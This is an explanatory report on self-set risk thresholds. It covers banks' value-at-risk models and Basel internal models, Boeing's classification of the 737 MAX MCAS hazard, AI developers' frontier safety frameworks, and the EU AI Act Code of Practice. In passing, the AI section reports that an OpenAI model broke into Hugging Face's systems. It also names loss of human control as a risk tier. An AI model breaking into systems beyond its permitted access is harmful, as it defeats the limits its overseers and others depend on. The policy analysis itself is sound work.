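Supervisors could avoid judging the bank's model at all. *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) analysed a Federal Reserve Board proposal under which a bank would decide how much capital to set aside for trading losses over a given period, and pay a penalty known in advance if it lost more. The Board had asked for comments on the idea in the Federal Register (1995).

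Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalty is £20 million and each extra £10 million of capital costs the bank £250,000 a quarter. Raising its commitment from £50 million to £60 million cuts the chance of a penalty from 3 to 1 per cent. This saves the bank 0.02 × £20 million = £400,000 on average, which is more than the extra capital costs. A further rise to £70 million cuts the chance from 1 to 0.5 per cent and saves only £100,000, so the bank stops at £60 million.

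A regulator who wanted more caution could raise the penalty. With a penalty of £60 million, the second step would save the bank £300,000, so the bank would take it. A heavier penalty makes the bank choose a more cautious figure, whereas a heavier fine for crossing a safety limit encourages a firm to write a looser limit. The regulator needs only a record of the bank's losses and does not have to judge its model.

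The main difficulty is that the penalty falls due just after the bank has lost a lot of money. Collecting it would weaken the bank further, so a regulator might hesitate to do so, and banks would know this. The threat is also least effective against a bank close to failure.

Suppose a bank with £50 million of capital considers a bet with an equal chance of gaining £100 million or losing £150 million. The bet loses £25 million on average. But shareholders can lose only the £50 million, so for them it is worth 0.5 × £100 million − 0.5 × £50 million = £25 million. Other lenders or the deposit insurer would bear the remaining £100 million loss. A penalty can't deter these shareholders, because a loss would leave the bank no capital to pay it with. Kupiec and O'Brien's analysis centres on a related problem, fixed-rate deposit insurance, which costs a reckless bank no more than a careful one.

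*Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998) describes a trial of pre-commitment with ten banking organisations from several countries. But regulators kept the system of models and multiples, and two groups of economists later measured how banks had used it.

### Banks that were short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, collected the value at risk and exceptions that 16 large American, Canadian and European banks reported between 2002 and 2013. Each of their 497 observations covers one bank in one quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, while an accurate model should produce about 0.63.

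That average combines very different periods. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. Their models were too cautious in calm markets and too optimistic when capital mattered most. One bank, UBS, had 25 exceptions in a single quarter.

Even a bank that reports its risk honestly can have unexpected losses in a crisis, so Begley and colleagues looked at what happened when a bank ran short of capital. Raising more capital is especially expensive for such a bank, so it has a stronger reason to understate its risk now and accept a higher multiple later. They compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was lower by one standard deviation, a measure of how much capital typically varied, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter.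 That increase was more than twice the overall average number of exceptions. They estimate that such a bank understated its risk by about 20 per cent, close to the understatement in the 97 per cent model above.

Taking more risk would not explain this result. A bank that doubles its bets should also double its value at risk, so its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in 100. But banks that were losing capital might have had the worst models. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between four and five exceptions. A bank expecting to stay below the line has a strong reason to be careful, while one expecting to cross it already faces extra scrutiny and has less to lose. Banks likely to be above the line averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 for those likely to stay below.

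However, only 24 observations fell in the group just above the line, and recent exceptions may be a sign of a bad model. The gap between the groups is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate understatement than its size suggests. The link with capital is more persuasive, especially since the banks' reported risk also responded less to past market volatility when they had less capital, as one would expect if they were choosing convenient assumptions. The researchers could not examine the models directly, though.

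In 2008 the capital requirement for trading averaged only 4.1 per cent of the banks' core capital, but it equalled about half of what they paid in dividends that year. A bank that cut its requirement by a fifth could therefore free a useful amount of money for its shareholders.

Value at risk also has faults that even an honest bank can't easily fix. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on trades in its Chief Investment Office. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, written when the known loss was $2 billion, pointed out that value at risk ignores liquidity risk, the danger that selling a position quickly will drive down its price.

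### Loans without a daily test

Loans make it easier to understate risk, because a borrower may take years to default. Under the first Basel agreement, regulators sorted loans into broad categories and required the same amount of capital for every loan in a category. This encouraged banks to choose the riskier loans in each category, because they paid more interest. The Basel II agreement, which took effect in 2007, let banks base their capital requirements on their own estimate of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year.

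Banks needed prior approval for their models. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and then had to check the model against actual defaults every year. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of settings between them. Approving a model was also a much less precise check than approving a number, because the bank would then use the model to produce thousands of new estimates.

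In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied loans recorded in a German central bank register covering 1,603 banks. Only 45 of these banks, mostly large ones, adopted the models. They moved their loans to the model-based rules in stages as supervisors approved each model, so the same company could have loans from two of these banks under different rules. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default, but the estimate affected capital at only one.

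For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of the chance of default were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they affected the capital requirement. For example, one bank might put the chance at 0.29 per cent when another, whose capital requirement didn't depend on the estimate, put it at 0.38. The lower estimates reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. But losses on these loans were similar or higher. Interest rates were also similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk when they set them. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for all the loans covered by the models by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

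Comparing two estimates for one company gives stronger evidence than comparing forecasts with defaults, because a recession would affect both estimates. A lack of data is also an unlikely explanation, since banks had to start with the models that had performed well. The understatement was largest where it saved the most capital, and it was worse when a bank could estimate more of the inputs itself.

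Banks' risk estimates for existing loans barely changed when those loans moved to the new system, and banks underestimated risk most on new loans. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. They think the new rules changed how banks used their discretion, and compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Their study doesn't settle whether the models did more harm than good, because the banks that adopted them also increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks.

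### A floor under the models

The next Basel agreement, Basel III, keeps internal models but limits banks' modelling choices and how far the models can reduce required capital. Its *output floor* requires a bank to calculate its risk by the standard method too, and to base its capital on at least 72.5 per cent of that total. If the standard method requires £100 million of capital and the bank's models require £60 million, the bank must hold £72.5 million.

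The floor protects against extreme understatement even if the supervisor can't find what is wrong with the model, but it does less about smaller errors. If an accurate model would also require £100 million, a bank could understate the requirement by 17.5 per cent, the top of the range in the German study, and still be £10 million above the floor. A bank whose loans are safe enough to need only £60 million has to hold £12.5 million more than its risk justifies. The floor therefore reduces what that bank gains from choosing safe loans, and that gain was the original argument for using models.

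The Basel Committee relies on national authorities to implement its standards, and American regulators were still revising their rules in 2026. On 19 March they proposed changes to the capital requirements for banks of all sizes, according to a post on Columbia Law School's blog.

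## Boeing's classification of hazards on the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have to forecast failures that are far too rare to check the way a supervisor can check a bank's forecast, by comparing it with results after every trading day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, expects the worst failures to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. The manufacturer therefore has to show by analysis that its design is safe enough, and it starts by deciding how bad each failure would be.

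### Severity decides the limit

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by their effects and gives each class a maximum average rate. The last column of the table applies those rates to an invented fleet that flies 75 million hours over its lifetime.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Events in 75 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 1 in 1,000 | 75,000 |
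| Major | Much more work for the pilots, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 750 |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to be reliable, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | 7.5 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 0.075 |

These rates are guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another method. But the regulation behind them requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any design in which a single failure could cause one.

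Moving a failure from catastrophic to hazardous therefore makes the limit 100 times looser and lifts the ban on a single cause. The FAA wrote the numbers, but the manufacturer makes the first classification, so in practice it proposes which number applies. (AI developers also classify the dangers of their own models.)

A hazard's class depends heavily on how the pilots respond, because a fault they correct at once may do no harm. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the chance of crew error. If pilots would recognise the problem and could fix it without excessive work, the analysis can assume they do.

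If a fault occurs once in 10 million hours and pilots fail to correct it one time in ten, it will cause a crash once in 100 million hours, ten times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. An analysis that assumes pilots always succeed would predict no crashes.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private parties. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a unit of Boeing employees examines Boeing's designs and decides on the FAA's behalf whether they comply with the rules. Boeing pays these employees, but the unit is supposed to be independent of the rest of the company.

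The fullest account of Boeing's hazard classification on the 737 MAX is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA convened the review after two MAX aircraft crashed. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and none of the FAA members had worked on certifying the aircraft.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of Boeing aircraft. The FAA initially let the unit accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and delegated more as the project went on. At first the FAA kept responsibility for reviewing the safety documents for the system later implicated in the crashes, but it later delegated those too, which left Boeing employees to judge Boeing's own account of the hazard.

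Most aviation authorities delegate work in this way, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review does not object to it in principle. It is concerned that the FAA knew too little to check the results, and it found signs of undue pressure on the unit's members. Members had to try to solve problems inside the unit before taking them to the FAA's experts.

### A system that grew during testing

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must assess the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect, but does not have to reassess the rest. This saves a lot of work, but an unchanged part can become more dangerous if a new system relies on it.

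The MAX had new engines and a modified body, and it risked failing the FAA's handling rules in tight turns at high speed. Boeing addressed this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so the company extended MCAS to low speeds. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, describes this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

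Boeing didn't update its safety assessment to cover the change. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the assessment went only as far as Revision C of the software requirements, which covered high speeds alone. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment therefore didn't need revising. An American reactor operator makes a similar judgement when it decides a change is too small to need approval.

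### How Boeing reached "hazardous"

Boeing classified a malfunction of MCAS as hazardous, which meant it should happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The system itself could therefore fail once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the limit.

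The reviewers said this was not the industry's standard approach. They thought the figure of one in 1,000 was meant to help choose test flights, not to make a system look more reliable. The figure also seems unsuited to a faulty sensor, which can make the software respond as if the aircraft were in an unusual manoeuvre when it is flying normally.

The classification relied on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a problem and three more to act. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. If the pilot took eight seconds, it would move more than two degrees.

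But a test pilot knows that a failure is coming and what to do about it, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight isn't expecting one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure, and the three-second part of it was decades old. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events they expected. The guidance asked manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so Boeing could use the standard figure without evidence that it suited MCAS.

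Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. If a crew undid only half of each one-degree movement, four activations would leave the stabiliser two degrees out of place.

### One sensor

MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the system did not compare sensors or limit its authority enough to contain the effects of a failure. The sensors were unchanged from the previous 737, so the Changed Product Rule did not prompt a fresh assessment of them.

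The classification made this design easier to defend. If Boeing had called the malfunction catastrophic, a design in which one bad sensor could cause it should not have passed. The FAA guidance then in force, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), also cautioned against single failures that would significantly reduce the crew's ability to cope, but Boeing assumed that the crew would cope with the malfunction.

Boeing did analyse a worse combination, in which the sensor on one side stopped working and the other sensor gave a false reading. It already considered this combination catastrophic, so it didn't repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. The reviewers objected that studying only the worst case had hidden the danger of a single false reading. A single failure is also more likely than two at once, so it deserved at least as much attention.

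### What the FAA knew

Boeing told some FAA staff about MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information was scattered across many documents and reached groups that did not work together. The documents Boeing submitted would not have shown the FAA's engineers which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Some of the certification papers never mentioned that MCAS had been extended to low speeds.

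The FAA received a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft manual for pilots. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of the system. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS were also less likely to recognise a malfunction within a second.

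Boeing's engineers did not draw attention to MCAS because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the 767. The reviewers did not think this made the system familiar, because the two versions differed in important ways. They believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible but uncertain, since the NRC's inspectors missed the shortcomings at San Onofre.

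### Two crashes and two defences

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a stabiliser that moves on its own, but the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

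The preliminary accident reports indicated that MCAS had activated on both flights and that the stabiliser had ended up far out of position. The crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had also expected MAX pilots to have experience on the previous 737, but the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

The harshest official account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. It blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributes to Boeing's capture of the agency. It also labels as "catastrophic" a ten-second MCAS scenario that a Boeing pilot tested.

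According to the committee, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review partly supported them, since it found that they had followed the rules for deciding which standards applied to the MAX. It was less sure about several other requirements and asked the FAA to check them again.

Boeing's defence is strongest on the four-second figure, which it took from the FAA's own guidance. Its defence of the safety assessment is much weaker, because no rule forced it to leave the assessment unchanged after expanding MCAS's role, and only Boeing knew enough to notice that the assessment no longer matched the system.

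In its own later review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. All three were part of the design that the FAA certified in 2017.

### Rules for the next assumption

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Section 115 led the FAA to put more emphasis on manufacturers clearly documenting how systems can fail and how long pilots will take to respond. The FAA did this in guidance it issued in 2024 alongside new safety regulations.

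A manufacturer that relies on pilots to correct a failure should now work with pilots and specialists in human behaviour to verify that the crew will notice the failure and can act in time. If the crew may not respond as expected, the manufacturer should consider what would happen to the aircraft and whether to change the system. Another FAA policy covers submitting an outline of new and changed systems to the agency at the start of a project to modify an airliner.

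These changes make it harder to hide a weak assumption in an internal paper. But the manufacturer still classifies the failure first, and the FAA still allows its delegates to use the guidance when judging the result. The improvement depends on whether someone outside the company has the time and knowledge to question the classification.

### Boeing gets a power back

In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The problem with MCAS was in the approved design itself, so checking that each aircraft matched the design would not have caught it.

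The FAA renewed the wider delegation in May 2025 for three years. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the two had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months, and let Boeing issue all the certificates again from 20 July 2026. Alternating weeks is a sensible test, because both sets of inspectors saw aircraft from the same factories. But the FAA published no figures in the announcement, and Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own.

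The FAA had an earlier plan, from 2023, to restore the power to Boeing. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a government inspector general found that the plan had no objective criteria and relied on only three inspections for the 787. The plan stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024.

The same article defends delegation on the grounds that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has more than 40,000. With that staff, the FAA could not repeat all of Boeing's work, but it could examine the few classifications that matter most to an aircraft's safety, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended when it asked for more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas.

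## Thresholds AI developers wrote before the law required them

When AI developers began publishing safety thresholds, no law required them to, and they did not need a regulator's approval. The FAA, by contrast, had the power to reject Boeing's classification of MCAS.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, spreading a practice that a few companies had already started.

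Twelve companies went on to publish frameworks, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored in detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. The companies had mainly promised to settle what they would find intolerable, but their frameworks were vague about it.

### From a test to a decision

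A safety framework pairs dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has strong enough safeguards. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development as well.

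In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised a full assessment whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, or after six months of improvements. If its staff couldn't show that the model was well below a threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply stricter safeguards. These included filters that block dangerous requests and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

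Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. They then reported their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults about changes to the policy.

Anthropic's staff had to prove to their own chief executive that a model was safe. A bank with too many exceptions also has to prove that its risk model is sound, but to its supervisor. A critic quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models, because holding one back might endanger the company.

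OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. A British nuclear operator that intends to reject its safety committee's advice must tell the regulator.

### How much help is too much

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that help beginners make biological or chemical weapons. The table compares the wording in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) with OpenAI's wording from April 2025.

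| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
| How much help | The model can "significantly help" them | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| What they could do | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
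| Compared with | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 |

The wording is fairly clear about who gets the help, but "significantly" and "meaningful" let the company decide how much help counts. Suppose 2 in 100 science graduates could make a certain weapon without the model and 5 in 100 could with it. The company could say that the model more than doubles the danger, or that 95 per cent of the graduates still fail. A critic points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

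Anthropic also has to judge what counts as "serious potential" for catastrophe. Its current threshold is narrower than its 2025 one, which covered any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is a useful safeguard. If a company instead compared each model with the tools already available, five successive models could each raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, and each increase would look small. A comparison with a fixed starting point would show the full ten-point increase by the fifth model. The American rule for reactor changes has no fixed starting point.

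More precise wording would not remove all the doubt. Anthropic says its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial involving real laboratory work but says the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived before such studies could finish. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as its policy required when it couldn't rule the danger out.

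### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text with a log of the changes, but it doesn't need permission from anyone outside the company. An American nuclear reactor operator can also make many changes without outside permission, but it needs permission to change the limits in its licence.

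Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme. In April 2026 Anthropic let the Trust demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and veto the reviewers.

Other changes relaxed requirements that Anthropic had struggled to meet. Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls under its first policy. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it had not designed some tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy mentioned. The next version extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse and that the science couldn't yet support a precise buffer. These arguments are reasonable, and a three-day delay is trivial, but a drug company that missed an approved limit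 would usually need the FDA's permission to relax it.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard to exclude theft by any sophisticated insider, such as an employee with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic said the main danger was many people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a handful of employees would hardly add to it. Anthropic loosened this part of the standard in the same month that it first put the stricter safeguards into use.

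A change can also make a threshold stricter in one way and looser in another. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons applied to a model that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, not just significantly help a team. Anthropic said the revision better matched the danger it had in mind. An outsider can't tell from the wording whether a given model would cross the new threshold sooner or later than the old one.

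Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed twice since February 2026. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. In July Anthropic clarified that this means faster progress than before, not just faster than it would have been without AI. If progress would otherwise have halved and AI tools restored its old pace, the model would not cross the threshold this way. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

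OpenAI has revised its thresholds too. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion as one of four dangers. The 2025 version dropped persuasion because, OpenAI said, it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument "entirely unpersuasive". In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

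### The promise to pause

Anthropic's most important revision was version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to use equally good temporary measures if a model needed stricter safeguards that weren't ready. If it couldn't, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

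Anthropic qualified the promise in a footnote, saying it might lower its requirements if a rival passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 replaced the general promise with narrower ones. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It promises to delay development or release as needed in two situations:

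- It has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every relevant rival can make such an argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

Both promises apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that helped a novice make a biological weapon would not trigger either promise unless it also crossed that threshold, although Anthropic does promise not to weaken its existing protections against such weapons. Anthropic has not promised to wait if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Under the current text, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

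Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also says that ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act, and that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

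Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest safeguards alone, citing a report by RAND, a research institute, that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a risk report every three to six months, in which it must say whether its models' benefits justify their risks. If the report relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must approve it. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

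Before this revision, Stelling and colleagues warned that companies which measure their risk against their competitors' could all weaken their standards together. For example, three developers might each refuse to pause because the other two won't. Each may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but all three could have paused safely if they had agreed to. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI also lets itself adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model.

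Anthropic has a fair point that one company can't control the whole industry's risk, and a promise it expected to break would have meant little. But the old promise was easier for outsiders to check, because they only had to ask whether Anthropic had the safeguards its policy required. Now they also have to ask whether the company has a "significant lead", which depends on what it knows about its rivals' unreleased models.

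### Marks out of 100

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They gave a score, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. The criteria are adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The assessment dates from December 2025, so Anthropic's score does not reflect the changes in version 3.0.

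The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice on every criterion. For example, if one company scored 80 for audits and 0 for testing, and another scored the reverse, each would average 40 with equal weights. A company that copied the first one's audits and the second one's testing would average 80. For the real frameworks, this combined score was 54 per cent, three times the median.

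| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which is also where AI developers could copy the most from older industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail. Appointing an auditor doesn't require a breakthrough in AI research, so immature science can't easily explain that gap.

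Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed, the same weakness that let NDMA into valsartan. Many left themselves free to decide whether to act, promising only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

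The scores are limited evidence. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they checked whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was. A company might also do more or less than it has written down. The benchmark came from an earlier proposal by a team that included some of the same researchers, so a company that disagreed with their idea of good risk management would score badly. Readers can still check each mark against the published quotations and reasoning.

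### The case for letting developers go first

Developers know their models best, and the right tests change quickly. These are mainly reasons to let companies propose the tests, and they don't explain why a chief executive should have the last word on the results. In 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring its board to approve tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. A regulator with fewer specialists would probably have found advance approval even harder.

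Early thresholds were also experiments, and some worked. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and that it could meet its stricter standard at a reasonable cost. Other companies have since adopted similar filters for requests about biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power.

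Some thresholds have also slowed companies down. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, and kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

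OpenAI probably lost valuable time to those pauses, so the framework was more than publicity. But another OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI also paused some work in response, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold would have achieved without the embarrassment of the break-in.

Both companies now also have separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. OpenAI's document draws on its Preparedness Framework to explain how the company meets new requirements in California and the European Union. A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary framework may be easier to drop.

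## Developer-set acceptance criteria under the EU AI Act

European law now requires developers of the most advanced AI models to control severe risks, but it leaves them to propose how much risk is acceptable. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to models with *systemic risk*, meaning a danger that is specific to the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold carries such a risk. Developers must test these models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

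These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Act does not define an acceptable level of risk. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its Safety and Security chapter. Following the chapter is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a developer could carry out every measure in it and still break the law.

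Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to other parts, especially on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so it may write more of its own rules than a signatory does.

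### From a test score to a release

Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, each signatory writes a framework that explains how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to divide each risk into *tiers*, which work like the capability thresholds in the voluntary frameworks. The tiers must be "measurable" and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. In the framework, the signatory also sets out which safeguards each tier requires and forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

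Every signatory must define tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A signatory therefore can't drop manipulation the way OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

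As a hypothetical example of a tier, suppose a developer tests its models on 100 simulated attacks on company networks. Its framework puts any model that completes 40 or more in a higher tier, which requires stronger safeguards before release. A new model completes 34, so this test does not put it in the higher tier.

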